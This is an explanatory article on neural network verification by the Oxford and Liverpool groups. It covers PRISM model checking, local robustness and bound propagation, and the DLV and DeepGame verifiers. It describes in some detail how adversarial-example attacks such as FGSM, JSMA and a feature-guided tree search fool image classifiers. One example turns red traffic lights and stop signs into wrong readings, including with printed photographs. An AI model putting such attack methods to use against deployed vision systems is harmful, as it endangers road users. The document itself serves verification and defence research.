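# Neural network verification at Oxford and Liverpool, from the PRISM model checker to probabilistic guarantees

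## The two groups, the PRISM model checker and the kinds of guarantee

Neural network verification is the effort to prove that a trained neural network gives acceptable answers on every input in a set, including untested ones. It is a recent branch of formal verification, which has done the same for circuits, protocols and ordinary programs for decades. Ordinary programs are easier to verify in one respect, because a person wrote them and so there is a design to reason about. A neural network is a very long formula whose coefficients (its weights) come from training on data rather than from a programmer's individual choices.

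Two British groups have worked on neural network verification since its early days. Marta Kwiatkowska leads the one at Oxford, and Xiaowei Huang, who spent two years with her there, leads the one at Liverpool. Kwiatkowska came to neural networks in 2016 from a neighbouring field, probabilistic model checking, where she and two colleagues had built PRISM, the most widely used tool.

### Careers and dates

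PRISM began at the University of Birmingham, which Kwiatkowska joined as a lecturer in 1994 after eight years in the same rank at Leicester. *PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2024) dates the start of development to 1998. The tool grew out of the doctorate that Dave Parker started under her that year. Gethin Norman, the third of PRISM's creators, had finished a doctorate with her in 1997. The first public release followed in 2001 and Parker's thesis in 2002. Kwiatkowska left for a chair at Oxford in 2007, according to Academia Europaea's *Marta Z. Kwiatkowska*. Parker worked as a research officer on one of her grants and then held a post at Birmingham before moving to the Oxford department for good in September 2022, by his own account in *David Parker*.

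Huang came to Oxford from the University of New South Wales. Huang's early papers are about logics of knowledge and strategy for groups of interacting agents, and a few, from 2011 onwards, already deal with probabilistic logics and their model checking. The University of Oxford's page *Marta Kwiatkowska* lists Huang among past group members, as a research officer from 2015 to 2017. The first verifier, DLV, appeared in 2017. Huang then moved to the University of Liverpool and founded the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory there.

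The two groups were never fully separate. Wenjie Ruan, a research officer at Oxford from 2017 to 2019, and Min Wu, Kwiatkowska's doctoral student from 2015 to 2020, both continued to write papers with Huang. Three other Oxford researchers, Luca Laurenti, Andrea Patane and Matthew Wicker, worked repeatedly on probabilistic guarantees. All three were doctoral students of Kwiatkowska's who stayed on or came back as researchers. FUN2MODEL, a five-year European grant that began in October 2019, funded much of this later work.

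In 2026 the two groups have rather different agendas. The Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS* describes her current focus as the "safety and robustness of automated decision-making in artificial intelligence". She and Parker have a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) for tasks where the reward depends on timing. Work on exact methods has also continued, and the online bibliography *Marta Z. Kwiatkowska* lists an exact verifier for graph neural networks among her August 2025 titles. Parker also works on a project supported since April 2025 by the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency.

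Huang has moved towards generative models. Liverpool coordinates RobustifAI, a €9.3 million European project with 18 partners that runs until 2028. Huang's group is also developing ways to estimate the probability of rare events, such as a prompt causing an AI agent to break its safety rules. This work is part of the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads.

### What PRISM computes

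The user of a model checker supplies a model, which lists every state the system can be in and the moves between states. The user also supplies a property to check, for instance that it is always possible to restart the system. The program then works through the model systematically and reports whether the property holds. In the probabilistic version, as Parker (2002) explains in *Implementation of Symbolic Model Checking for Probabilistic Systems*, both the moves and the properties involve probabilities. A typical property is that the probability of a shutdown is at most 0.02. Parker adds that the result is only as dependable as the model, and this caveat applies to everything PRISM has produced.

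The simplest such model is a Markov chain, in which the next state is purely random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, a hypothetical machine working through a job has three states, and each row gives the probabilities for its next step.

| From | working | finished | failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0.9 | 0.0998 | 0.0002 |
| finished | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

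The requirement is that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000. In PRISM's property language that is `P<0.001 [ F "failed" ]`, where F stands for "at some point in the future". Let $p$ be the probability that a working machine ever fails. It can fail at once, or carry on working and face the same odds again; if it finishes, it can no longer fail. So

$$p = 0.0002 + 0.9\,p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{0.0002}{0.1} = 0.002.$$

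One job in 500 fails and the requirement is false, even though the risk at any single step is only 1 in 5,000.

The answer changes if the requirement has a deadline. Let $p_k$ be the probability of failure within $k$ steps. Then $p_1 = 0.0002$ and each later value is $p_k = 0.0002 + 0.9\,p_{k-1}$, which gives 0.00038 after two steps, 0.00094 after six and 0.00104 after seven. The machine therefore meets the requirement for six steps but not for seven. Properties with deadlines are common in practice. In *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2016) give the example of an airbag that must deploy within 20 milliseconds of the trigger with probability at least 0.999.

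PRISM does the same calculation with one unknown for each state. The number of states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the system, which makes large systems difficult to analyse. Much of Parker's thesis is about a compressed data structure that exploits regularities in the model. Parker used it to analyse models with more than 7.5 billion states.

A Markov decision process adds choice. Suppose the machine also has a fast setting, on which each step carries on with probability 0.5, finishes with 0.4996 and fails with 0.0004. Each fast step is twice as risky as a slow one, but the job is over sooner, so the total risk is only $0.0004/0.5 = 0.0008$. The machine therefore meets the requirement if the operator always picks fast, but not if the operator always picks slow. PRISM computes the lowest and highest possible risks, here 0.0008 and 0.002. If the highest risk meets the requirement,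 the machine is safe whatever the operator does. PRISM also produces a policy, a rule for choosing the setting, that achieves the lowest risk.

A stochastic game has several players, whose aims may conflict. Suppose the operator and a saboteur take turns at the switch, with the operator going first. The operator's best choice is always fast, and the saboteur's is always slow. If $p$ is the risk when the operator is about to choose and $q$ the risk when the saboteur is, then $p = 0.0004 + 0.5\,q$ and $q = 0.0002 + 0.9\,p$, so $p \approx 0.00091$. The operator can therefore keep the risk under 1 in 1,000 whatever the saboteur does. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, has handled such models since 2013.

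All of these numbers come from solving equations. Statistical model checking takes less computation: it simulates the system many times and counts the outcomes. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, note that it works particularly well on Markov chains with a finite time horizon, where there are no choices to resolve. It returns an estimate with a margin of error. Ten thousand simulated jobs on the slow machine would show about 20 failures, giving a 95% confidence interval for the failure probability of roughly 0.0011 to 0.0029, which is only just narrow enough to distinguish the machine from one that meets the requirement.

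### Robustness, and what a verifier can promise

An image classifier, by contrast, has no sequence of states. Once trained, it usually involves no randomness either, so the same picture always gets the same answer. The typical question is whether small changes to the picture can change that answer.

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, so that a person would still label it the same way but the network now misclassifies it. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green is enough to make the network classify the light as green.

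Local robustness is the absence of such failures around one given input. Let the network $f$ produce one score $f_i$ for each class $i$ and answer with the class that scores highest. Let $x$ be an input whose correct label is $y$. Then $f$ is locally robust at $x$, up to distance $\epsilon$, if

$$\forall x' \in \mathbb{B}_p(x,\epsilon):\ \arg\max_i f_i(x') = y.$$

Here $\mathbb{B}_p(x,\epsilon)$ is the ball of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and $p$ determines how to measure distance. With $p=\infty$, every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$; with $p=2$, the distance is the straight-line distance; with $p=0$, it is the number of pixels that change. The largest $\epsilon$ for which the property holds is the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from $x$ to its nearest adversarial example.

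This formula omits the human judge. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) includes one in its definition of an adversarial example, but an algorithm cannot consult a person, so in practice a small distance stands in for "a person would see no difference". This substitution is reasonable for tiny distances and gets worse as the distance grows. The survey gives the example of a driving network that turns left instead of right once researchers add rain to the scene. Rain changes many pixels but should not change the steering, so a proof about a small ball does not apply to it.

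A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe case safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict and so finds a violation whenever one exists. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Many verifiers that are both sound and complete turn the network into logical formulas or linear constraints and pass these to a general solver, whose running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Because computers round their arithmetic, an implementation can also be unsound even when the underlying method is sound. Huang and colleagues cite a report that Reluplex, one of the best-known complete verifiers, gave wrong answers, with rounding as the suspected cause.

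### Two ways to bound a network's output

A ball contains infinitely many points, so no program can test them all. Most methods in this field therefore compute bounds on the network's output over the whole ball.

One way uses a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If $L$ is such a constant for a score $f$, then

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L\,\lVert x' - x\rVert,$$

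and over a ball of radius $d$ the score stays between $f(x) - Ld$ and $f(x) + Ld$. Apply this to the lead that the winning class has over its closest rival. If the lead is 0.6 and its Lipschitz constant is 4, no change smaller than $0.6/4 = 0.15$ can overturn the answer. The smallest valid constant is hard to find for a large network. Too high a value does no harm beyond shrinking the radius one can prove. Too low a value makes the proof wrong, which is why Huang and colleagues object to a method that estimates the constant from samples.

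The other way, bound propagation, pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a range that must contain every output. Most networks in this literature consist of ReLU neurons. Each adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $h$, then outputs $h$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, a neuron computes $h = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. So $h$ lies between −2 and 2, and the neuron's output $z_1$ lies between 0 and 2.

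That is already a valid bound, but it has forgotten how $z_1$ depends on the inputs. A better method keeps two straight lines, one below the ReLU curve and one above. If $h$ runs from $l$ to $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

$$0 \;\le\; z_1 \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(h-l) \;=\; \tfrac{2}{4}(h+2) \;=\; \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1.$$

The upper lines give a tighter bound than plain ranges at the next layer. Suppose a second neuron computes $z_2$ in the same way from $x_1 - x_2$, and the next layer computes $z_1 + 3z_2$. Plain ranges bound this by $2 + 3\cdot 2 = 8$. The upper lines add up to $2x_1 - x_2 + 4$, which is at most 7 because part of $x_2$ cancels. The true maximum is 6, at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$.

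If safety means staying below 7.5, the lines prove the network safe but the plain ranges do not. If it means staying below 6.5, the network is still safe, but neither method can prove it, so a verifier using either one must answer "unknown". Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. Splitting each undecided neuron into two cases, $h$ positive and $h$ negative, resolves this, because within each case the neuron is linear and the bound is exact. Two undecided neurons give at most four cases, but fifty give up to $2^{50}$, about a quadrillion.

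### Five kinds of guarantee

The two groups' work includes five kinds of guarantee, which are easy to confuse because three of them are probabilities. A toy classifier that takes a single number as input is enough to show the differences. The right answer is A everywhere between −1 and 1, but the network answers A only up to 0.998 and B above it. The given input is $x = 0$. In the formulas, $\hat y(x)$ is the network's answer at $x$, $y$ the right answer, $r(x)$ the maximum safe radius and $\mathbb{B}$ the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$.

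| Guarantee | Formula | For the toy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exact over a region | $\forall x' \in \mathbb{B}:\ \hat y(x') = y$ | true for $\epsilon = 0.99$, false for $\epsilon = 1$ |
| Approximate with a bounded error | $a \le r(x) \le b$ and $b - a \le \delta$ | $0.99 \le r(0) \le 1.00$, so the error is at most 0.01 |
| Probability over random inputs | $\Pr_{x' \sim D}\,[\hat y(x') = y] \ge c$ | 0.999, if $D$ is uniform between −1 and 1 |
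| Probability over weights | $\Pr_{w \sim \text{posterior}}\,[\forall x' \in \mathbb{B}:\ \hat y_w(x') = y] \ge c$ | 0.7, under the posterior described below |
| Probability of failure in use | $\Pr_{x \sim \text{Op}}\,[\hat y(x) \ne y] \le c$ | 0.1, if a tenth of real inputs lie between 0.998 and 1 and the rest between −1 and 0.998 |

The exact guarantee is local robustness as defined above. The approximate one gives lower and upper bounds on a number instead of a yes or no. Some programs compute anytime bounds, which tighten as the program runs and are valid whenever it stops. Others compute only one of the two bounds. A lower bound on the safe radius is enough to prove robustness up to that distance, while an upper bound usually comes from an adversarial example the program has found.

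A probability over random inputs requires a choice of distribution $D$. If $D$ is a distribution of perturbations around one input, the result is that input's probabilistic robustness. If $D$ is uniform over a region, the probability is the share of the region's volume on which the network satisfies the required property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define their "quantitative property" as this kind of volume ratio.

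The probability over weights applies to a different kind of network, a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over all the weights that are plausible given the training data, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights. The posterior safety probability is the share of the posterior belonging to weights that give the right output on the whole input region. The inputs are not random. The 0.7 in the table assumes that 70% of the posterior belongs to weights that output A on the entire interval, and that the other 30% belongs to weights that give a wrong output somewhere on it.

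The probability of failure in use depends on the operational profile (Op in the table), which is the distribution of inputs the system will receive. The same network that is right on 99.9% of the interval fails one time in ten if its users keep sending it numbers close to 1.

Programs often estimate these probabilities from samples, which may be unrepresentative, so the result also carries a confidence level. For example, if a network makes no errors on about 3,000 random inputs, this supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that its error probability is below 0.001. The 95% means that if the true error rate were 0.001 or more, the network would answer all 3,000 inputs correctly at most about one time in twenty.

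## DLV: searching an image's neighbourhood layer by layer

DLV (Deep Learning Verification) was the Oxford group's first verifier for neural networks. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues described the method in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* in October 2016, and an extended version followed in 2017 as an invited paper at CAV, a leading conference on computer-aided verification. They wanted an exact guarantee that the network gives the same answer throughout a region around a given image.

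This guarantee does not involve probability. Huang and colleagues mention the traditional measure of a classifier, its risk, which is the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn from some distribution. They set risk aside because they were interested in the safety of individual decisions, and they add that the distribution is hard to estimate accurately in high dimensions. They neither use nor cite PRISM. DLV relies on Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic have a solution. DLV shares with model checking the general plan of reducing a question to a finite number of cases and working through all of them.

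### Regions, manipulations and ladders

The method starts from a region around the image $x$ in which, by assumption, a person would give every picture the same label. Huang and colleagues define such regions for hidden layers too. As $x$ passes through the network, the neurons of layer $k$ take particular values. Call the list of these values $a$, the activation of $x$ at layer $k$, and let $\eta_k$ be a region around it. Layer 0 is the image itself. If $c(b)$ is the class that the rest of the network assigns to an activation $b$, the network is safe at $x$ on $\eta_k$ when

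$$\forall b \in \eta_k:\ c(b) = c(a).$$

At layer 0, with a ball as the region and an image that the network classifies correctly, this is local robustness.

To search a region, a program needs a finite set of points. Digital images have a finite set because each pixel takes one of 256 levels, but the set is far too large to search. Even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale picture can move up or down by at most one level, there are $3^{784}$ possible pictures, a number with 375 digits.

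DLV therefore moves in larger steps. A manipulation raises or lowers some of the values by fixed amounts, and its start and end points are opposite corners of a box. From the end point DLV can apply another manipulation. A ladder is a chain of them that begins at $a$ and stops when the next step would leave the region. All the ladders together form a tree, with one branch for each manipulation available at each point. Huang and colleagues require that the tree leave out no branch and that the boxes cover the whole region. The network is then safe with respect to the manipulations if the class never changes along any ladder $a = b_0, b_1, \dots, b_j$:

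$$\max_{\text{ladders}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{j-1} \big[\,c(b_t) \ne c(b_{t+1})\,\big] = 0,$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a change of class and 0 otherwise.

This property is weaker than safety on the region, because DLV classifies only the rungs of the ladders, and a box also contains points between its corners. Theorem 1 proves the easy direction, that if the network is safe on the region, no ladder can show a change of class, whatever the manipulations. Theorem 2 proves the converse, but requires the manipulations to be minimal. If they are, and no ladder shows a change of class, the network is safe on the whole region. A manipulation is minimal unless two smaller ones lead to the same end point through an intermediate point whose class differs from the class at either end.

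A toy example shows why the condition matters. Suppose a network takes a single number as input and answers A everywhere from 0 to 1, except between 0.3 and 0.4, where it answers B. Steps of 0.5 from 0 give the ladder 0, 0.5, 1. All three points get the answer A, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations even though it is unsafe. The step from 0 to 0.5 is not minimal, because it skips 0.35, where the answer differs from the answer at both ends. Steps of 0.05 are minimal for this network, and they reach the B region. But choosing 0.05 with confidence requires knowing roughly how wide that region is. Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal manipulations is not practical. They instead keep making the steps smaller, which in a discrete space must end at the unit step.

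The DLV paper calls the method unconditionally sound, meaning that the violations it reports are real, and complete if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that it misses none. The two terms are more often used the other way round, in which case DLV's soundness depends on minimality. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey with its own implementations of many verifiers, accordingly lists DLV as always complete but sound only when the search tree is minimal. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) omits the condition and calls DLV "sound and complete".

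### From one layer to the next

DLV can start at the input or any hidden layer and works towards the output. At each layer it chooses a region and a set of manipulations and searches the ladders. It stops if it finds a change of class and otherwise goes on to the next layer. Huang and colleagues justify the use of hidden layers by the common view that deep networks gradually transform an image into a form in which the classes are easy to separate.

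The region and manipulations at each layer must meet two conditions. The region, mapped back through the layer, must cover the previous layer's region. Each of the previous layer's manipulations must also be refinable, meaning that a chain of new manipulations leads from the same start to the same end. The new ladders therefore include every point on the old ones, usually with more points in between. It follows (Theorem 3) that if the search at layer $k$ finds no change of class, the search at layer $k-1$ could not have found one either. If the manipulations at some layer are also minimal, the network is safe on that layer's region by Theorem 2, so by the covering condition it is also safe around the image.

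Huang and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network has three hidden layers of 20 neurons each and is more than 99% accurate after training on 5,000 points. They chose the point $x = (3.59, 1.11)$ and the square extending one unit from it in each direction, $[2.59, 4.59] \times [0.11, 2.11]$. With steps of size 1, the search at the input layer checks nine points: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. The network puts all nine in the same class, so it is safe with respect to these manipulations, although the class changes elsewhere in the square.

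At the first hidden layer, DLV picks two of the 20 neurons, numbers 17 and 19, and lets their values vary by 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction. The new grid, translated back into the plane, includes points that were not among the first nine, and the class changes at one of them. If DLV had stopped at the input layer, it would have reported the square as safe.

An activation in a hidden layer's region may not correspond to any input, so DLV goes back one layer at a time to recover an input that produces it. For layers made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU layers, it uses Z3 to search the previous layer's region for values that lead to the activation. For layers that use the smooth, S-shaped sigmoid function, it applies the inverse function directly. If Z3 finds no such values, DLV discards the activation. Otherwise it runs the network on the recovered input to get the class. People can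 look at a misclassified image, and developers can use it for further training.

### What the program leaves out

On real image classifiers the full method would take far too long, so the program takes shortcuts that the theorems do not cover.

DLV varies only some of the neurons and holds the rest fixed. At the starting layer, its rule of thumb is to pick the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average, on the reasoning that extreme values carry the most explicit knowledge about the image. Huang and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by their derivatives, which worked less well.

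The program then divides the selected neurons into small groups, called features, and assumes that these are independent so that it can deal with them one at a time. With 150 neurons in groups of five, this reduces the size of the problem from the order of $2^{150}$ to $30 \times 2^5 = 960$. But the program misses any change of class that requires several features to change together in a combination it never tries.

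Refinement is also only approximate. Huang and colleagues found that exact refinement led to very small steps and unacceptable running times. Their program therefore lets the end of an old manipulation lie anywhere in the box between two successive rungs of a new ladder, rather than exactly on a rung, provided the two rungs are no more than a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 for the network in the plane and to 1.0 for all the image classifiers. At the starting layer of those classifiers, each selected neuron could go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay as it was, so the program tried only three values per neuron. The argument that pixels are discrete does not help here, because the values of hidden neurons are not restricted to whole steps.

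An adversarial example from DLV is therefore a much stronger result than a verdict of "safe". Anyone can check the example by running the network on it, whereas "safe" means only that DLV searched a selected part of the region, on a coarse grid, and found no adversarial example.

### Experiments

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on four image classifiers, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Images | Parameters in the network | Starting layer | Neurons DLV could vary there |
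|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 600,810 | first hidden | 150 of 21,632 |
| CIFAR-10, small colour pictures in 10 classes | 1,250,858 | first hidden | 500 |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs in 43 classes | not stated | first hidden | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 138,357,544 | second | 20,000 of 3,211,264 |

DLV changed the network's classification of most of the digits by altering at most 100 neurons, and some needed fewer than 30. The search took up to several minutes per image. With a limit of 40 neurons, DLV could also search every layer up to the output and declare them all safe.

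DLV's verdict on one CIFAR-10 picture depended on the limit. It found no change of class with limits from 25 to 125 neurons, but with a limit of 145 it produced a version that the network classifies as a truck. For other pictures in this set, with a limit of 500, DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find an adversarial example. The changes were visible to people.

DLV altered an image of a stop sign so that the network, which had classified the original with a confidence of 1.0, classified it as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79. The search took about 20 minutes. DLV needed only seconds and a smaller change to make the network classify a speed limit of 80 as one of 30, with a confidence of 0.99.

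The largest network was VGG16, a 16-layer classifier. Changing 6,346 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, made the network classify one photograph of a street sign as a bird house. For another street sign, DLV found no misclassification within its limit of 20,000 neurons, and Huang and colleagues report that sign as safe for that many changes. This result rules out very little, because the limit is only 0.6% of the layer. It does show that DLV can run on a network of this size, which no exact verifier of the time could do.

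They also compared DLV with two attacks, which are programs that look for adversarial examples without searching exhaustively. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses the network's derivatives to find influential pixels and changes them by an amount set by the parameter $\theta$. The test set was 500 randomly selected digits. The distances below are averages over the successful attacks only, and a smaller distance means a less conspicuous change.

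| Method and setting | Success rate | Average $L^2$ distance | Average $L^1$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, 150 neurons | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, 450 neurons | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, $\theta = 0.1$ | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
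| JSMA, $\theta = 0.4$ | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

At comparable success rates, DLV's attacks changed images more than JSMA's but less than FGSM's. FGSM was the fastest of the three. DLV took one or two minutes per image, and JSMA took about ten, though in that time it covered all ten classes. In these runs DLV followed a single path, changing features in a fixed order. It also has a slower mode that explores many paths by Monte Carlo tree search. On one picture of a 7, this mode found a smaller change than JSMA did (an $L^2$ distance of 0.14 against 0.17).

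The same figures show that a user who took DLV's "safe" verdict to mean that an image was robust would often have been wrong. With 150 neurons, DLV found no adversarial example for about 105 of the 500 images, whereas JSMA at its stronger setting failed on about 5. So at least roughly 100 images had an adversarial example that DLV missed. This does not contradict the theorems, since those examples may lie outside the region DLV searched or between the points of its grid.

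### Coverage against scale

The verifier Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the same conference as DLV, extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLU neurons, so that it covers every point of a continuous region. Katz and colleagues object that DLV's verdict of "safe" depends on the assumption that its finite sets of points correctly represent the infinite regions. They write that their own method can rule out "irregularities hiding between the discrete points".

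That coverage took a lot of computing. Katz and colleagues' test networks, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons each. Proving one property on 41 of these networks took more than four and a half days of computing in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on four others. General-purpose solvers did much worse. Given a whole network, Z3 solved none of eight simple test problems within four hours, while Reluplex solved each of them in 93 seconds or less. Z3 is the solver inside DLV, so this result helps explain why DLV never gives it a complete network.

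Huang and colleagues reply in the 2017 version of their paper that practical networks have far more than 300 ReLU neurons. Their digit classifier has 630,016, and they doubt that a method which encodes the full network can scale to that size. They also consider the benefits of continuous coverage "not yet clear", because linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples. Their reasoning seems to be that a nearly linear network rarely behaves unexpectedly between neighbouring points.

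The point about size is fair, but the comparison favours DLV, because Reluplex covers all 300 neurons, whereas DLV varied at most 150 of the 21,632 in the digit classifier's first layer. The argument from linearity is weaker because it concerns what usually causes adversarial examples, and a verifier has to exclude the unusual ones as well. In the paper's own two-dimensional example, nine points agreed on the class, yet a change of class was missed. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a later survey of verification methods, a violation can be missed unless the grid is fine enough to capture all the key points.

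Ian Goodfellow had helped to devise the FGSM attack and Nicolas Papernot the JSMA attack, and Huang and colleagues thank both for discussions of the DLV paper. Goodfellow and Papernot's *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) credits DLV with scaling to ImageNet classifiers, far beyond an earlier verifier that its developers had demonstrated on fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. But Goodfellow and Papernot object to DLV's assumption that only some of the hidden neurons matter for a given input. DLV could miss an adversarial example that works through one of the neurons it ignores, so it cannot give an absolute guarantee.

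This criticism is more damaging in practice, because smaller steps would partly answer the objection from Katz and colleagues but would still miss changes to any neuron that the program holds fixed. Goodfellow and Papernot also point out that DLV and Reluplex's robustness checks examine only the neighbourhoods of particular inputs, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that a network will receive.

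An early reader, who blogs at decomposition.al, welcomed the layer-by-layer approach in *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* but wondered what the assumption about human judgement could mean for a hidden layer. A person can say whether two pictures show the same thing, but can hardly say whether two lists of neuron values are close enough to deserve the same label. This matters for the main image experiments, in which DLV started at a hidden layer and its region was a box of neuron values. A "safe" result on such a box does not give a distance in pixels, so it cannot be compared with a proof of local robustness up to a given $\epsilon$. When DLV does find an adversarial example, people can look at the recovered image and judge for themselves.

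In their later survey, Huang and colleagues repeat the claim that DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, and they acknowledge its high complexity. They class it with methods that compute converging bounds rather than with verifiers that give exact answers, although DLV outputs a verdict for each layer and no bounds on a safe radius.

### The code and its successors

DLV's code is still public but almost certainly no longer used. The Liverpool laboratory's copy, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)* by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, has installation instructions that require Python 2.7 and early versions of machine learning libraries that have long been obsolete. The instructions still describe the software as under active development and give Huang's old Oxford email address. ProVerB's *PV1 DLV*, an entry in a catalogue of verification tools last updated in February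 2023, lists the latest publication about DLV as July 2017.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* includes a simplified version of DLV that replaces the SMT solver with evenly spaced samples and bound propagation. This version declares a network safe only if the bounds prove it, so it is sound but incomplete, the reverse of the original. At Oxford, Matthew Wicker, Min Wu and their co-authors returned to the condition in Theorem 2. According to Huang and colleagues, this work showed that a Lipschitz constant for the network can guarantee that manipulations are minimal, because it limits how much the output can change between adjacent grid points.

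## DeepGame: robustness as a two-player game

DeepGame is a program that computes upper and lower bounds on an image's maximum safe radius, the distance to its nearest adversarial example. It grew out of a fast method for finding adversarial examples. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska described the method in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and presented it in 2018 at TACAS, a conference on verification tools. Wicker was then still at the University of Georgia. Unlike DLV, the method is black-box, meaning it needs the network's outputs but not its weights or hidden layers.

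### Searching an image by its features

Wicker and colleagues choose which pixels to change using the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), an older computer vision algorithm that involves no neural network. SIFT picks out distinctive spots in an image, such as patches darker or lighter than their surroundings. Each spot, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, roughly a measure of its importance. Keypoints do not cover the whole image, so Wicker and colleagues centre a bell-shaped probability distribution on each one and weight it by response strength. Every pixel then has some chance of being selected, and pixels near strong keypoints have the highest chance.

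The search is a game in which two players take turns. The feature player picks a keypoint. The pixel player picks pixels around it and raises or lowers their values, and the next round starts from the altered image. A play ends when the network gives the wrong answer or the image leaves the search region. The reward for an adversarial example is one divided by its distance from the original, so the feature player gets the highest reward for the smallest change. The pixel player can help the feature player, oppose it, or act as "nature", which draws pixels at random from the distribution.

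Wicker and colleagues estimate that this game has about $1000^{20}$ states for small images such as MNIST digits and $50000^{100}$ for ImageNet photographs. They write that this is too many states for the exact and near-exact methods of probabilistic verification, the field to which PRISM-games belongs. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known for its use in programs that play Go.

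The root of the tree is the original image and each branch is a move. The program works down from the root, favouring moves that have led to high rewards but also trying some that it has rarely tried before. At the edge of the tree it adds new moves, and from each one it plays the game to the end at random. It then passes the reward back up the path, which affects the branches it favours next. After enough rounds it makes the best move and starts again from the resulting image. The user can stop the program at any time and keep the best adversarial example found so far.

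A complete search would always find the closest adversarial example that the permitted moves can reach. Kwiatkowska goes further in the slides for a 2018 lecture, *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, concluding that if the tree search fails to find an adversarial example, none exists. That is true only if the search is complete and the steps are small enough. Wicker and colleagues concede that waiting for the search to finish may be impractical, and they let the program stop after a set number of iterations without improvement.

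### The first experiments

In the experiments the pixel player cooperated, and each move set one pixel to its highest or lowest value. The experiments used 1,000 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of one minute per image. On MNIST the game changed 14.1 values on average, compared with 8.5 for the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, which uses the network's gradients, and 17 and 20 for two versions of JSMA. On CIFAR-10 the game changed 9 values and the two JSMA versions changed 25 and 20. CW changed 5.8 pixels, each of which has three colour values, so it may have changed anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 values. Wicker and colleagues took the figures for the other attacks from an earlier paper, so the comparison is only approximate.

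The method's most alarming results were on a network that had won a competition, run by the dashboard camera company Nexar, to recognise red and green traffic lights. The network was more than 90% accurate. Each image has 37,632 values, and changing an average of 4.85 of them changed the network's answer. The search took 0.3 seconds per image. Wicker and colleagues then tried to turn every answer into "green". They succeeded on all of the about 500 images not already classified as green, changing an average of 3.23 values, or about one pixel.

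They also photographed traffic lights in Oxford, altered a picture to fool a widely used object detector, printed it, and photographed the print from several angles and distances. The detector still misclassified it. They were responding to a claim that camera movement makes adversarial examples harmless. A few successful photographs are enough to refute that claim in its general form, but they don't show how often such an attack would work on a moving car.

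### Two quantities and two kinds of first player

None of these results puts a lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) added one in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, and their program is called DeepGame. The five authors included all three from the earlier paper. The final version was published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020.

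DeepGame deals with two quantities. If $N(\alpha)$ is the class that the network gives to image $\alpha$, the maximum safe radius is

$$\mathrm{MSR}(\alpha) = \min_{\alpha'}\ \{\,\lVert \alpha - \alpha'\rVert \;:\; N(\alpha') \neq N(\alpha)\,\}.$$

Feature robustness measures how far an attacker must go if someone else decides which part of the image the attacker may change at each turn. It alternates between the worst feature for the attacker and the best change within that feature:

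$$\mathrm{FR}(\alpha) = \max_{\lambda_1}\,\min_{m_1}\,\max_{\lambda_2}\,\min_{m_2}\cdots\ \lVert \alpha - \alpha'\rVert,$$

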